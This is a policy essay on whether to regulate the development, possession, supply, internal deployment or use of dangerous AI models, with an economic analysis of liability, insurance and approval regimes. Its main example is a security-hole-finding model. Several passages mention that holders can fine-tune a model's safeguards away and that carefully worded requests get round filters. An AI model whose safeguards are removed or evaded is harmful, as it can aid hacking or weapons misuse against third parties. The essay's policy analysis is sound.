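# Regulating the sale and possession of dangerous AI models, and the comparison with drugs, guns and cars

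## What is being controlled: the model, its sale, its possession or its use?

Most laws on dangerous tools punish the harm that people do with them. Almost anyone may buy a kitchen knife, but stabbing someone is a crime. For a smaller group of products, lawmakers also set rules that apply before any misuse. A company needs approval to sell a new drug, many countries require a licence to own a gun, and a car must meet safety standards before it goes on sale. Some AI models can now find ways to break into computer systems, and governments are debating whether to control who may build, sell and keep such models, or only what people do with them.

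A model here is a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The weights set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. During training, the developer feeds the network text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. But the result is a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

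### Buying answers or holding the model

A hosted model stays on the provider's computers. The customer sends questions through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call on another) and buys the answers, but never possesses the model. The provider can put a filter in front of the model, keep records of what people ask, close an account or replace the model quickly.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and the customer holds the model itself. In between, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data, and some developers publish weights under terms that restrict their use. The most important legal distinction is whether the weights have left the developer's control, because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a holder can fine-tune a model's safeguards away and the developer cannot recall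 it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops casual users, but determined people will find a copy elsewhere. Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can adapt one to a language that no large developer serves.

Open-weight models are too close in capability to the best closed models for lawmakers to ignore them safely. Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were less than a year behind, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months.

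### Five points at which law can act

A law can act on an AI model's development, possession, supply, deployment inside the developer's own company, or use. The ability to find security holes shows how these differ. A security hole is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do things the program's owner never intended. A model that finds such holes helps owners close them and criminals exploit them. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of "zero-day" holes, meaning ones the software's makers do not yet know about.

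A rule on development applies to the company that trains the model. It could require permission before a large training run, tests for hacking ability partway through, or better protection against theft. It can't easily single out hacking ability, because nobody has to build that separately. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose strength in security follows from its skill at understanding and changing complex software. Banning the training of models that find security holes would therefore come close to banning the training of any model that programs very well.

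A possession rule applies to anyone who holds a model's weights, whatever they do with them. Holders might have to register, pass a background check, store the file securely or delete it. For Mythos Preview, the rule would cover Anthropic and perhaps the cloud companies through which it sells access, but not its customers, who don't have the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, the rule would cover every security firm, student and hobbyist with a copy. It would also cover thieves, but might do little to stop them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

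Supply rules bind anyone who sells a model, gives it away, publishes its weights or offers it as a service. Anthropic has restricted supply voluntarily. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, Anthropic did not make it generally available because of the large jump in its abilities. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A supply rule could require sellers to make this kind of choice, by checking who is buying and refusing some of them. For published weights, the equivalent is a condition on release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer has shown it to be.

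Deployment inside the developer's company is easy to overlook because nothing is sold. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system still in development, an internally deployed one is already doing useful work. Staff often have a version that complies with any request, and it may have permission to run or change the company's code. The strongest tool for finding security holes may therefore be one that no customer has seen. Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities on its own during internal testing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). A rule at this stage would require the developer to tell a regulator which models its staff use, and to limit who may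 use them without safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers more than 20 legal texts, concludes that in most of them the word "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release. Perhaps a harder problem than the wording of the law is that regulators cannot find out for themselves what a company is running, as Kwon and Casper point out.

A rule on use applies to the person using the model. For example, breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, with or without AI. Such a rule needs no definition of a dangerous model, and it lets a bank search its own software for security holes with the same tool a thief would use to attack it. *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes rules close to the user as precise in this way. It also notes that enforcing them requires someone to monitor what users do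 and a defendant within the court's reach. Courts often can't reach an anonymous hacker abroad.

How much each point matters depends on how the developer releases the model. The provider of a hosted model supplies it continuously, and can cut off a customer it notices probing a power company's software. The developer of an open-weight model supplies it once, and after that only the holders and users are left to regulate. A 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA found that use and misuse are harder to monitor when people run a model on their own machines than when they reach it through an API or a website. Any decision to allow the supply of open weights therefore has to be right the first time.

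### The tools

Lawmakers have a fairly small set of tools, and most of them could apply at more than one of the five points.

| Tool | What it requires | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A developer, seller or holder tells an authority about the model | Before harm |
| Licence | A person or firm obtains permission before training, supplying or holding a model | Before harm; the authority can withdraw it later |
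| Approval | A supplier submits evidence on a particular model and waits for an authority's decision | Before harm |
| Ban | Nobody may make, supply, hold or use the thing in question | Before harm, with punishment for breaches |
| Testing duty | The developer checks the model for dangerous abilities, alone or with outsiders | Before release, and again as the model changes |
| Disclosure duty | The developer publishes or reports safety plans, test results or accidents | Before harm for plans and tests, after it for accidents |
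| Liability | Whoever is legally responsible for a harm pays the victims | After harm, though the prospect of paying acts earlier |

LawAI counts liability, in the last row, as both kinds of tool because a company pays after the injury, but the fear of having to pay may make it more careful beforehand.

A testing duty alone lets the developer decide whether to release a model, even after poor test results. Approval regulation gives that decision to an authority. *Certified Safe* (2024) singles it out as a particularly promising regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Under a testing duty, Anthropic would still have decided who got Mythos Preview, whereas approval regulation would have required it to get an authority's permission.

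Registration can be used to restrict models as well as record them. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two American research centres held in the summer of 2023, described a registry, similar to company registration, under which nobody could legally use, sell or buy an unregistered model. The developer would report the computing power used to develop the model, its test results and its security practices. The authority would get this information without having to judge whether the model was safe, which there was no agreed way to do at the time.

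### The licensing proposal of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was the first full statement of the case for licensing frontier AI. It was written by 24 people from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, not all of whom endorsed every claim. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Because the definition covers models that only might have such abilities, rules would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. The paper's examples of these abilities include hacking on a catastrophic scale and helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons.

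Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating the development of models as well as their use. One was that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, had seemed to appear suddenly. Users then find more abilities after release, through better prompts or by connecting the model to other software. The researchers acknowledged that others disputed the sudden jumps, but their argument doesn't really depend on them, because a skill that nobody tested for comes as a surprise even if it grew gradually.

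Another reason was that safeguards on a released model are unreliable. People get round them with carefully worded requests, and whether a request is harmful may depend on facts that the developer cannot see. For example, a bank's engineers and a thief might ask the model the same question about finding security holes.

Their remaining reason was that models spread. Training one of the most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars and running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. A thief could also take a model before its developer released it, and a rule that begins at the point of sale would then come too late. Training costs have since risen about tenfold,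 which leaves an authority fewer developers to watch, but open-weight models lag only a short time behind the most advanced ones, which leaves it less time to act.

On this view, a licence lets regulators act before a breach, whereas fines come after it. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two kinds of licence. One, a licence to deploy, would be required before a developer could release a new frontier model widely. The developer would get it by showing that it had met set safety standards, much as a drug company must properly test a drug before selling it. The standards they sketched were graded by risk. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses might be released with identity checks on customers and close monitoring. If the developer could not reliably reduce a model's severe risks, it would not release the model, and it would guard the weights against theft and consider deleting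 them.

A licence to develop a model would come earlier and have different requirements, such as security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought that a licence to deploy might not be enough by itself, partly because models could be stolen and partly because companies use them internally and test them on small groups long before launch. Some models might never be released generally. They admitted that requiring permission at the development stage is less common in other industries, but they found precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights. Most people there who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections, which is in effect a control on possession.

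Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing only for activities where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that early rules would be badly designed and hard to change, that regulators would lack expertise and that established companies would gain power. They conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Toner and Fist also listed licences to train models among the ideas that would be difficult to carry out at the time, because good practice in managing the risks was immature, agencies lacked staff who understood the technology, and a heavy burden might push developers to design systems that fell just outside the rules.

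US legislatures have so far mostly required AI companies to disclose information rather than seek permission. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering something closer to the 2023 idea, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft combined a legal duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to stop a model's release.

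## When is it better to control a dangerous product in advance than to punish harm?

The duty of care in the Senate draft would make a careless company pay its victims after an accident, while the power to stop a release could be used before anyone was harmed. Economists have compared these methods for decades, mostly for factories, cars and oil tankers, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

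### Costs that fall on strangers

A negative externality is a harm to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. If a chatbot gives a company's staff bad answers, the company will pay less for it or buy another, so the seller has a reason to improve it even without a law. If a criminal uses the same chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the loss falls on the hospital, which had no part in the sale. Because that loss doesn't reduce the seller's profit, sellers supply too much of the risky product and spend too little on making it safe.

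Liability law tries to correct this by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard economist Shavell (2008) explains why this can work. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident does. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. If a firm always pays for the harm it causes, that sum is also its own expected cost, so it chooses the amount of care that is best for society. The court has to observe the harm, but it doesn't need to know what the right precautions were. This is an advantage for AI, because few judges or officials could identify the right precautions.

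Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts mostly keep this rule for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. They usually apply the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard the court sets. A firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider doing less of the activity. Shavell points out that the same problem affects anything that is hard to write into the standard of care, including research and development. A court would find it much harder to judge whether an AI company should have trained such a capable model at all than whether the company tested it properly before release.

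### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell named four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law broadly made the right choices. It leaves ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly restricts many activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

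If a firm understands its product better than officials do, the law should let it choose its own precautions and make it pay for mistakes. An AI developer has the test results and the engineers, so it knows more than an agency about most questions. But nobody knows much about the risk of catastrophe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismissed such worries as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Governments know some things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to make biological weapons. Only the people who use a model know what they intend, which favours punishing those who cause harm over guessing who might.

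The next factor is whether the injurer can pay for the harm. Someone who can't is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters them only up to the value of what they own. Suppose a firm has $10 billion, and its product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $100 million safeguard would halve that chance. This would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the firm's expected liability by only $5 million, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't give the firm enough reason to buy the safeguard.

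| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Firm's expected liability | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The safeguard would cost $100 million and save society $500 million, but it would save the firm only $5 million, so the firm won't buy it. The firm would need assets of $200 billion before the purchase paid for itself. Raising the damages doesn't help, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has. The firm is also too willing to launch the product. If it expects to earn $50 million, it will go ahead, even though the launch imposes $1 billion of expected harm on other people.

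Firms can also reduce the assets they expose to liability. In 1990, when it became clear that a new US law would effectively remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back shipments to the United States in tankers they owned or managed. An AI company facing unlimited liability might similarly release its riskiest model through a small subsidiary.

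Most people who misuse a model have less money than any developer, and a lone hacker may own little more than a computer. The threat of prison deters people who have no money to lose, but it can't grow in proportion to the harm. Someone who expects to die in an attack, or who lives where the police won't look for them, may ignore it.

Injurers also escape liability when nobody can trace the harm to them. A hospital whose records a criminal has encrypted may never learn which model helped, or whether any did. If the criminal ran an open-weight model at home, no company has a record of the conversation. Even where a record exists, the developer can argue that the criminal would have managed with a rival's model, and the law generally makes a defendant pay only for losses it caused. The standard economic remedy is to raise the damages. If courts hold an injurer liable with probability q, Shavell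 explains, damages of h/q for a harm of h restore the right incentive, so a firm that victims can identify one time in five should pay five times the harm. A large developer could pay the $50 million this requires for a $10 million loss, but the firm in the example has only $10 billion and could not pay the $25 billion required for a $5 billion loss.

The last factor is the cost of running each system. Regulators have to inspect safe products along with dangerous ones, while courts get involved only after someone is hurt. But Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. In the example above, the safeguard brings society a net gain of $400 million, so an agency that got the firm to install it would be worth having if it cost less than that. Only a few companies train frontier models, so supervising them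 costs relatively little. Supervising everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model would cost far more.

Liability works well for everyday harms, such as libel by a chatbot, because the developer can pay and the victim knows whom to sue. The economic case for acting in advance applies to harms that exceed the developer's assets or that nobody can trace. Its weakest point is that an authority has to judge a risk that even the experts disagree about.

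### When the developer and the regulator disagree

The simple theory of liability assumes that the firm knows its own risks. Guerreiro and colleagues drop that assumption in an economic model where a single developer has already built an AI system and can sell it to N identical households. Nobody knows how much harm the system will do to people who don't use it. The developer's sincere view of that harm is at least as optimistic as society's.

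Leave aside any harm to the users themselves. Let u be what the system is worth to each user, and let D and S be the developer's and society's estimates of the harm that each extra user does to one household. The developer's own exposure to the harm is χ, which is 1 if it suffers as much as a household does and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. Without regulation, the developer sells the system to everyone if

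u ≥ χD,

whereas society would want that only if

u ≥ (N + χ)S.

With a million households and χ = 1, the developer counts only one of the million and one shares of harm that society counts. The developer's optimism widens this gap, because D is no larger than S.

In the first of two periods, the developer can sell to everybody or run a beta test, releasing the system to a limited group to see what happens. In the second, it sees any results and decides whether to sell widely or withdraw. A test with m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes information certain and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, a test on 100 people has a 10 per cent chance of producing useful information, and one on 2,500 people has a 50 per cent chance. Each extra tester raises that chance by less than the one before, but exposes outsiders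 to just as much harm. An unregulated developer will sometimes choose to run a test, but it will make the test too large because most of the harm falls on others.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare several policies, including full liability, under which the developer pays for all the harm that occurs. Full liability produces the best outcome if the developer and society agree about the risk, but an overly optimistic developer underestimates how much it will have to pay. If the firm in the earlier example had unlimited money but believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would expect the safeguard to save it $5 million. That is the same saving it expected when it had only $10 billion and could pay for only a hundredth of the harm, so it again wouldn't buy the safeguard.

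The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm, which would correct for the developer's optimism about harm to other people. The developer may still underestimate the risk to itself and overestimate the benefit of a test because it is confident of a good result. To correct for these errors too, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, but every developer would then claim to be pessimistic to lower its tax. With a single tax rate, some tests would be too large and others too small.

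The policy that works in this model is a compulsory test followed by approval. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the number of people in the test, and afterwards either approves wider sales or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer wants to sell at least as many copies as the cap allows, so it sells exactly that number whatever it believes, and the regulator doesn't need to know what that is. The policy also works when the developer can't pay for large harms, because the cap applies regardless of the developer's wealth.

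The result depends on what the economic model includes. In the version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles published in 2023, approval was not enough, because the developer also chose how novel its system would be and had an incentive to build something too risky. The best practical policy was compulsory testing combined with liability, which came close to the ideal even when the developer's liability was limited. The 2026 version adds disagreement about the risk, but it starts with a finished system and so leaves out the choice of what to build. Real developers make that choice every time they plan a training run. A law that relied only on approval before sale would leave the choice to them, so liability would still be useful for discouraging them from building systems that are too risky.

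Guerreiro and colleagues also favour the regulator by judging every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the developer's optimism proved correct, the same policy would needlessly hold back a useful product. They accept that liability works better where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risk, and courts can make injurers pay.

The 2026 version also covers irreversible releases. Such a system cannot be withdrawn after a test, so the best policy is to allow it only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the two-stage policy suits hosted models much better.

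### Keeping liability at the centre

Some proposals try to improve liability instead of replacing it. The law could require a developer to hold a minimum amount of money or to buy insurance, as many countries already require of drivers. Suppose the firm in the example had to insure against $200 billion of harm. A fair premium would be $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The saving would equal the cost of the safeguard, and if the firm had to buy more coverage, it would save more than the safeguard cost.

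This works only if the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place. Shavell explains that when insurers can't observe how careful a customer is, full cover removes the customer's reason to be careful. An AI insurer would therefore need staff who could inspect a developer's tests and security, much as a regulator would. It would also need enough money to pay claims, and a $1 trillion claim could be more than the insurer could pay as well. Insurers seem to be moving away from AI. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related claims from the policies they sell to companies. A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban.

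The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, and the developer's conduct also risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk. In the example, the firm's expected liability falls $990 million short of the expected harm. Suppose the product also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, meaning a minor accident of the same kind. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion for the near miss would make up the difference, and the firm could just afford them. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 100, the damages would have to be $99 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. The method therefore works only for disasters that are usually preceded by smaller accidents. It also requires a court to estimate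 the probability of something that has never happened, which critics think regulators can't do.

The law could also make suppliers pay for the harm their customers cause, which economists call vicarious liability. A gunman can rarely compensate the victims of a shooting, but the shop or the manufacturer might be able to. Suppliers who had to pay would charge more or turn away risky buyers. This works best when the supplier has some control over the customer. The provider of a hosted model has that control, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up most of it by releasing the weights.

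Opponents of making gun manufacturers pay for the harm guns cause argue that the law would not also reward them for the benefits. If burglars avoid a shop because the owner may be armed, the manufacturer earns nothing for the burglaries prevented, so opponents say full liability would make guns too expensive. Supporters reply that there is no reason to expect the unpriced benefits and harms to be similar in size, and that a government which believes in the benefits can estimate them and pay a subsidy. Opponents doubt that any government could do this well, because nobody can count the crimes that guns prevent and people would cheat a scheme that rewarded preventing them.

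The objection is stronger for AI than the gun example might suggest. Suppose a model would bring society $2 billion in benefits, of which the developer would earn only $300 million. A safeguard costs $100 million, and the expected harm with it in place is $500 million. Society would gain $1.4 billion from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $300 million and wouldn't release the model. Subsidies are one solution. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest another for innovations that are worth more to society than to the innovator, which is to set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove the liability of firms that comply. Advance control would then encourage a release that full liability would have prevented. But a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe already escapes most of its liability for one, so reducing liability makes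 sense only if the standards also cover catastrophes.

### How much would a regulator need to know?

A licensing authority may misjudge the risk and demand a useless safeguard or miss a necessary one. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* compares regulation, which fails because the regulator doesn't know how risky each firm is, with liability, which fails because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Either can work better than the other, but using both is generally best. A regulator that can't tell firms apart can set a minimum safety standard for all of them, and the prospect of being sued gives the riskier firms a reason to do more.

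Uncertainty about the risk matters less for some decisions than for others. Requiring the $100 million safeguard is worthwhile as long as the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A regulator that believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 could be overestimating it fivefold, and the requirement would still break even. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, society would spend $100 million to save an average of $5 million. That $95 million loss is much smaller than the $400 million society loses on average by going without the safeguard when the chance really is 1 in 1,000. Overestimating the risk does more damage when it leads to a ban, because society gives up everything the product would have been worth.

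Another objection is that some risks come to light only after release. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". Economic theory gives him some support. Guerreiro and colleagues cite 2024 work by Joshua Gans, which found that the chance to learn about AI's social costs can justify spreading it faster if people can later stop using it. Their own model also treats release as a source of information, but it differs from Altman's view on who decides how many people take part and what happens after a bad result.

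Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as a real example of the limited testing they have in mind. They write that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. But such a test may reveal little about misuse, because the partners Anthropic chose are unlikely to attack a power station. A trial with well-behaved customers can show that a model is very good at finding security holes, but not how many criminals would use it or how much harm they would do. It would also probably end without a disaster whether the chance of one was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, so for rare harms an authority would have to rely more on red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the model do damage. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming but leave it out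 of their analysis to keep it simple.

An authority could also require a developer to offer a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights. If harm appeared in that time, the developer could still withdraw the model. But customers of the hosted service would use the model with the provider's filters, while people who later downloaded the weights could run it without them.

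## Why do some argue for regulating only use, and what are the replies?

Tests, approvals and delayed releases are all ways to control a model before anyone misuses it. Some programmers, academics and investors think the law should instead deal only with what people do with AI. Some of these critics want new rules for risky uses, such as AI in hospitals, while others think existing laws against fraud, hacking and other harms are nearly enough.

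### A tool that nobody can make safe

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, reviewed a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that proposed licensing, and developed the review into an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a computer that is useful for writing letters but can't be used for blackmail. Howard also describes a model as a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, and that affects nothing until someone connects it to a system that acts on the result. Howard concludes that using a model can cause harm, but developing one can't be harmful in itself. On this view, the only way to guarantee that people never misuse a model is to withhold it and let them query it only through a narrow, filtered service.

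The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a similar point about electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?* traces Ng's case to an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model. An email asking customers to confirm their bank details is routine if the bank sends it and fraud if a thief does, even though the text may be identical. A model that refused every request a thief might make would also refuse much of the bank's work.

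The argument does show that no test can certify a general-purpose model as harmless. But a rule can be worth having even if it only makes harm rarer, as the safeguard in the earlier example did by halving the chance of a disaster. The argument from context is also weaker for some abilities than for others. Millions of people need help with emails, but very few need detailed help with making a virus spread more easily, and most of those work in laboratories whose identity a provider could check. Hacking is in between, because defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions.

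A law on uses also has to say which uses it covers. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a speaker told Canadian parliamentarians that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and compared regulating them one by one to a losing game of whac-a-mole. The speaker limited this argument to the more extreme risks, which come from the model itself. A hospital regulator can still write sensible rules for AI that reads X-rays.

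### Harmful acts are already illegal

Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would rely mostly on existing laws. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Perault points out that killing someone with a hammer is murder, but lawmakers have no special rules for making hammers. Governments likewise don't regulate the basic protocols behind the internet, the web and email, but they can prosecute someone who uses email to commit fraud. Perault would spend public money training prosecutors to handle AI cases. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, including AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in light rules for developers.

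John deVadoss argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2026 that enforcement belongs at the point of service, where an AI product reaches its users. This works for hosted models, but nobody is providing a service when a person runs downloaded weights at home.

The threat of prison does little to deter anonymous attackers abroad or people who expect to die, and it may not deter reckless people either. A curious student who sets an AI agent to probe other people's networks may never think about prison, because the student doesn't intend any harm.

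A ban on possessing the model wouldn't deter most of these people either. Someone prepared to commit mass murder won't worry about the penalty for keeping an unregistered file. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* similarly argues that hostile states and scammers ignore the licence terms that developers attach to published models. A supplier is easier to deter, because it has an address, a bank account and a business to lose. The difficulty of deterring users with punishment is therefore a much better argument for controlling supply than possession.

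For most AI models, Perault's approach is probably enough. If a model helps people write fake reviews or cheat on an exam, the damage is limited and often traceable, and the police or a court can deal with it afterwards. The approach fails for models that could help one person do enormous damage, because once the damage is done there may be nobody left to punish, or no punishment that would repair it.

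### Protecting the targets instead

Howard's answer is to protect whatever a criminal would attack or need. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous virus, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends that regulators look at the whole chain of events leading to a harm instead of focusing on the AI system.

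Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, and they have continued to support it since Claude Mythos Preview appeared. In May 2026, they argued in *AI as Normal Technology* against "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A presidential order stopping a company from selling a model because criminals might misuse it would rank high on all three criteria. They think such an order might still be justified, but it would need a much stronger justification than an ordinary rule.

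Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, where control has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These efforts have had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rival states can match the best models within months. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every form of advance control. They put voluntary testing before release low on their scale, and say that, done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare.

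Resilience and advance control need each other, because control can delay a danger while defenders prepare for it. After someone finds a security hole, the software's maker has to write a repair and every user has to install it, which may take years at a hospital with old equipment. In their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that licensing would gain a few years at most, which they considered too little to justify it. But if defenders need two years to repair the most important systems, a two-year delay is very valuable. It is less clear whether licensing could still gain that much time, now that open-weight models follow the best closed ones by less than a year. Even a few months would help with software that its makers can repair quickly, but would help less against a new virus, since a vaccine may take longer than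 that to develop and distribute.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may take political attention and money away from improving computer security. Developers would pay most of the cost of a licence, so the money need not come out of a hospital's security budget. But political attention is harder to divide between the two efforts, and a government that had restricted a model might well think it had dealt with the problem.

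### Who pays for use rules?

The policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulating use, which people often assume is the lighter option, can be much heavier than regulating models, because many more companies use AI than develop it. Suppose a rule on models costs each of 10 developers $20 million a year, and a rule on use costs each of 100,000 companies $10,000 a year. The rule on models would cost $200 million a year in total, and the rule on use would cost $1 billion.

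Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include small choices on the way to a larger one. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. It might also have needed one for using a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar burden in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and expect such rules to discourage companies from trying new uses of AI.

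This criticism applies to Howard, who supported the proposed EU rules for high-risk applications, but it has little force against Perault, who wants few new rules. Perault's version depends more on punishment, though, so it has more trouble with people whom punishment doesn't deter. Rules like HB 1709 don't solve that problem either, because a criminal planning to break into a power company won't write an impact assessment. Such rules address unfair treatment by banks and employers, and a licence for frontier models would be a poor substitute for them.

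### Would licensing concentrate power?

Howard worries most about who would hold the unrestricted model. Ordinary customers would get a filtered service, while people inside a few companies could fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it for anything. Howard thinks that if AI became extremely powerful, those people could become more powerful than any state, and everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the weights. New companies would need official permission to compete. The software developer Willison (2024) quotes Howard's later statement that making the creators of general-purpose tools liable for misuse would leave such tools to big businesses with well-funded legal teams.

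Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against relying on a few models. If thousands of apps run on the same model, a single security flaw affects them all. If every employer uses the same model to sort job applications, a person it wrongly rejects may be rejected by all of them. And if most people write and talk through a handful of chatbots, the companies behind them gain a lot of influence over what it is acceptable to say.

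How many more competitors a licensing rule would exclude depends on which models need a licence. Suppose complying costs $10 million. That adds 2 per cent to the cost of a $500 million training run, but a start-up with $5 million couldn't pay it. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are developing frontier systems. The cost of training already keeps almost everyone else out, so a rule confined to the most expensive models would exclude few additional competitors. A rule that also covered cheap models would do the damage that Perault and Howard fear.

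Their objection is most serious for open-weight frontier models. Published weights let a university or a small company use a powerful model without asking its developer for permission, and a ban on publishing them would take that away. The case for control is also strongest here, because the release cannot be undone. A ban would certainly hurt many honest users, while the harm it prevents may be unlikely but very large. A ban is therefore easier to defend for a model that testers have found exceptionally dangerous than for every model above a certain size.

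Power can also become concentrated without licensing. Anthropic chose the fifty or so organisations that first received Mythos Preview, and no law specified which ones. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy abilities that matter to national security. A statute could make access fairer by requiring a developer to publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal, or less fair by giving the choice to officials who favour established firms.

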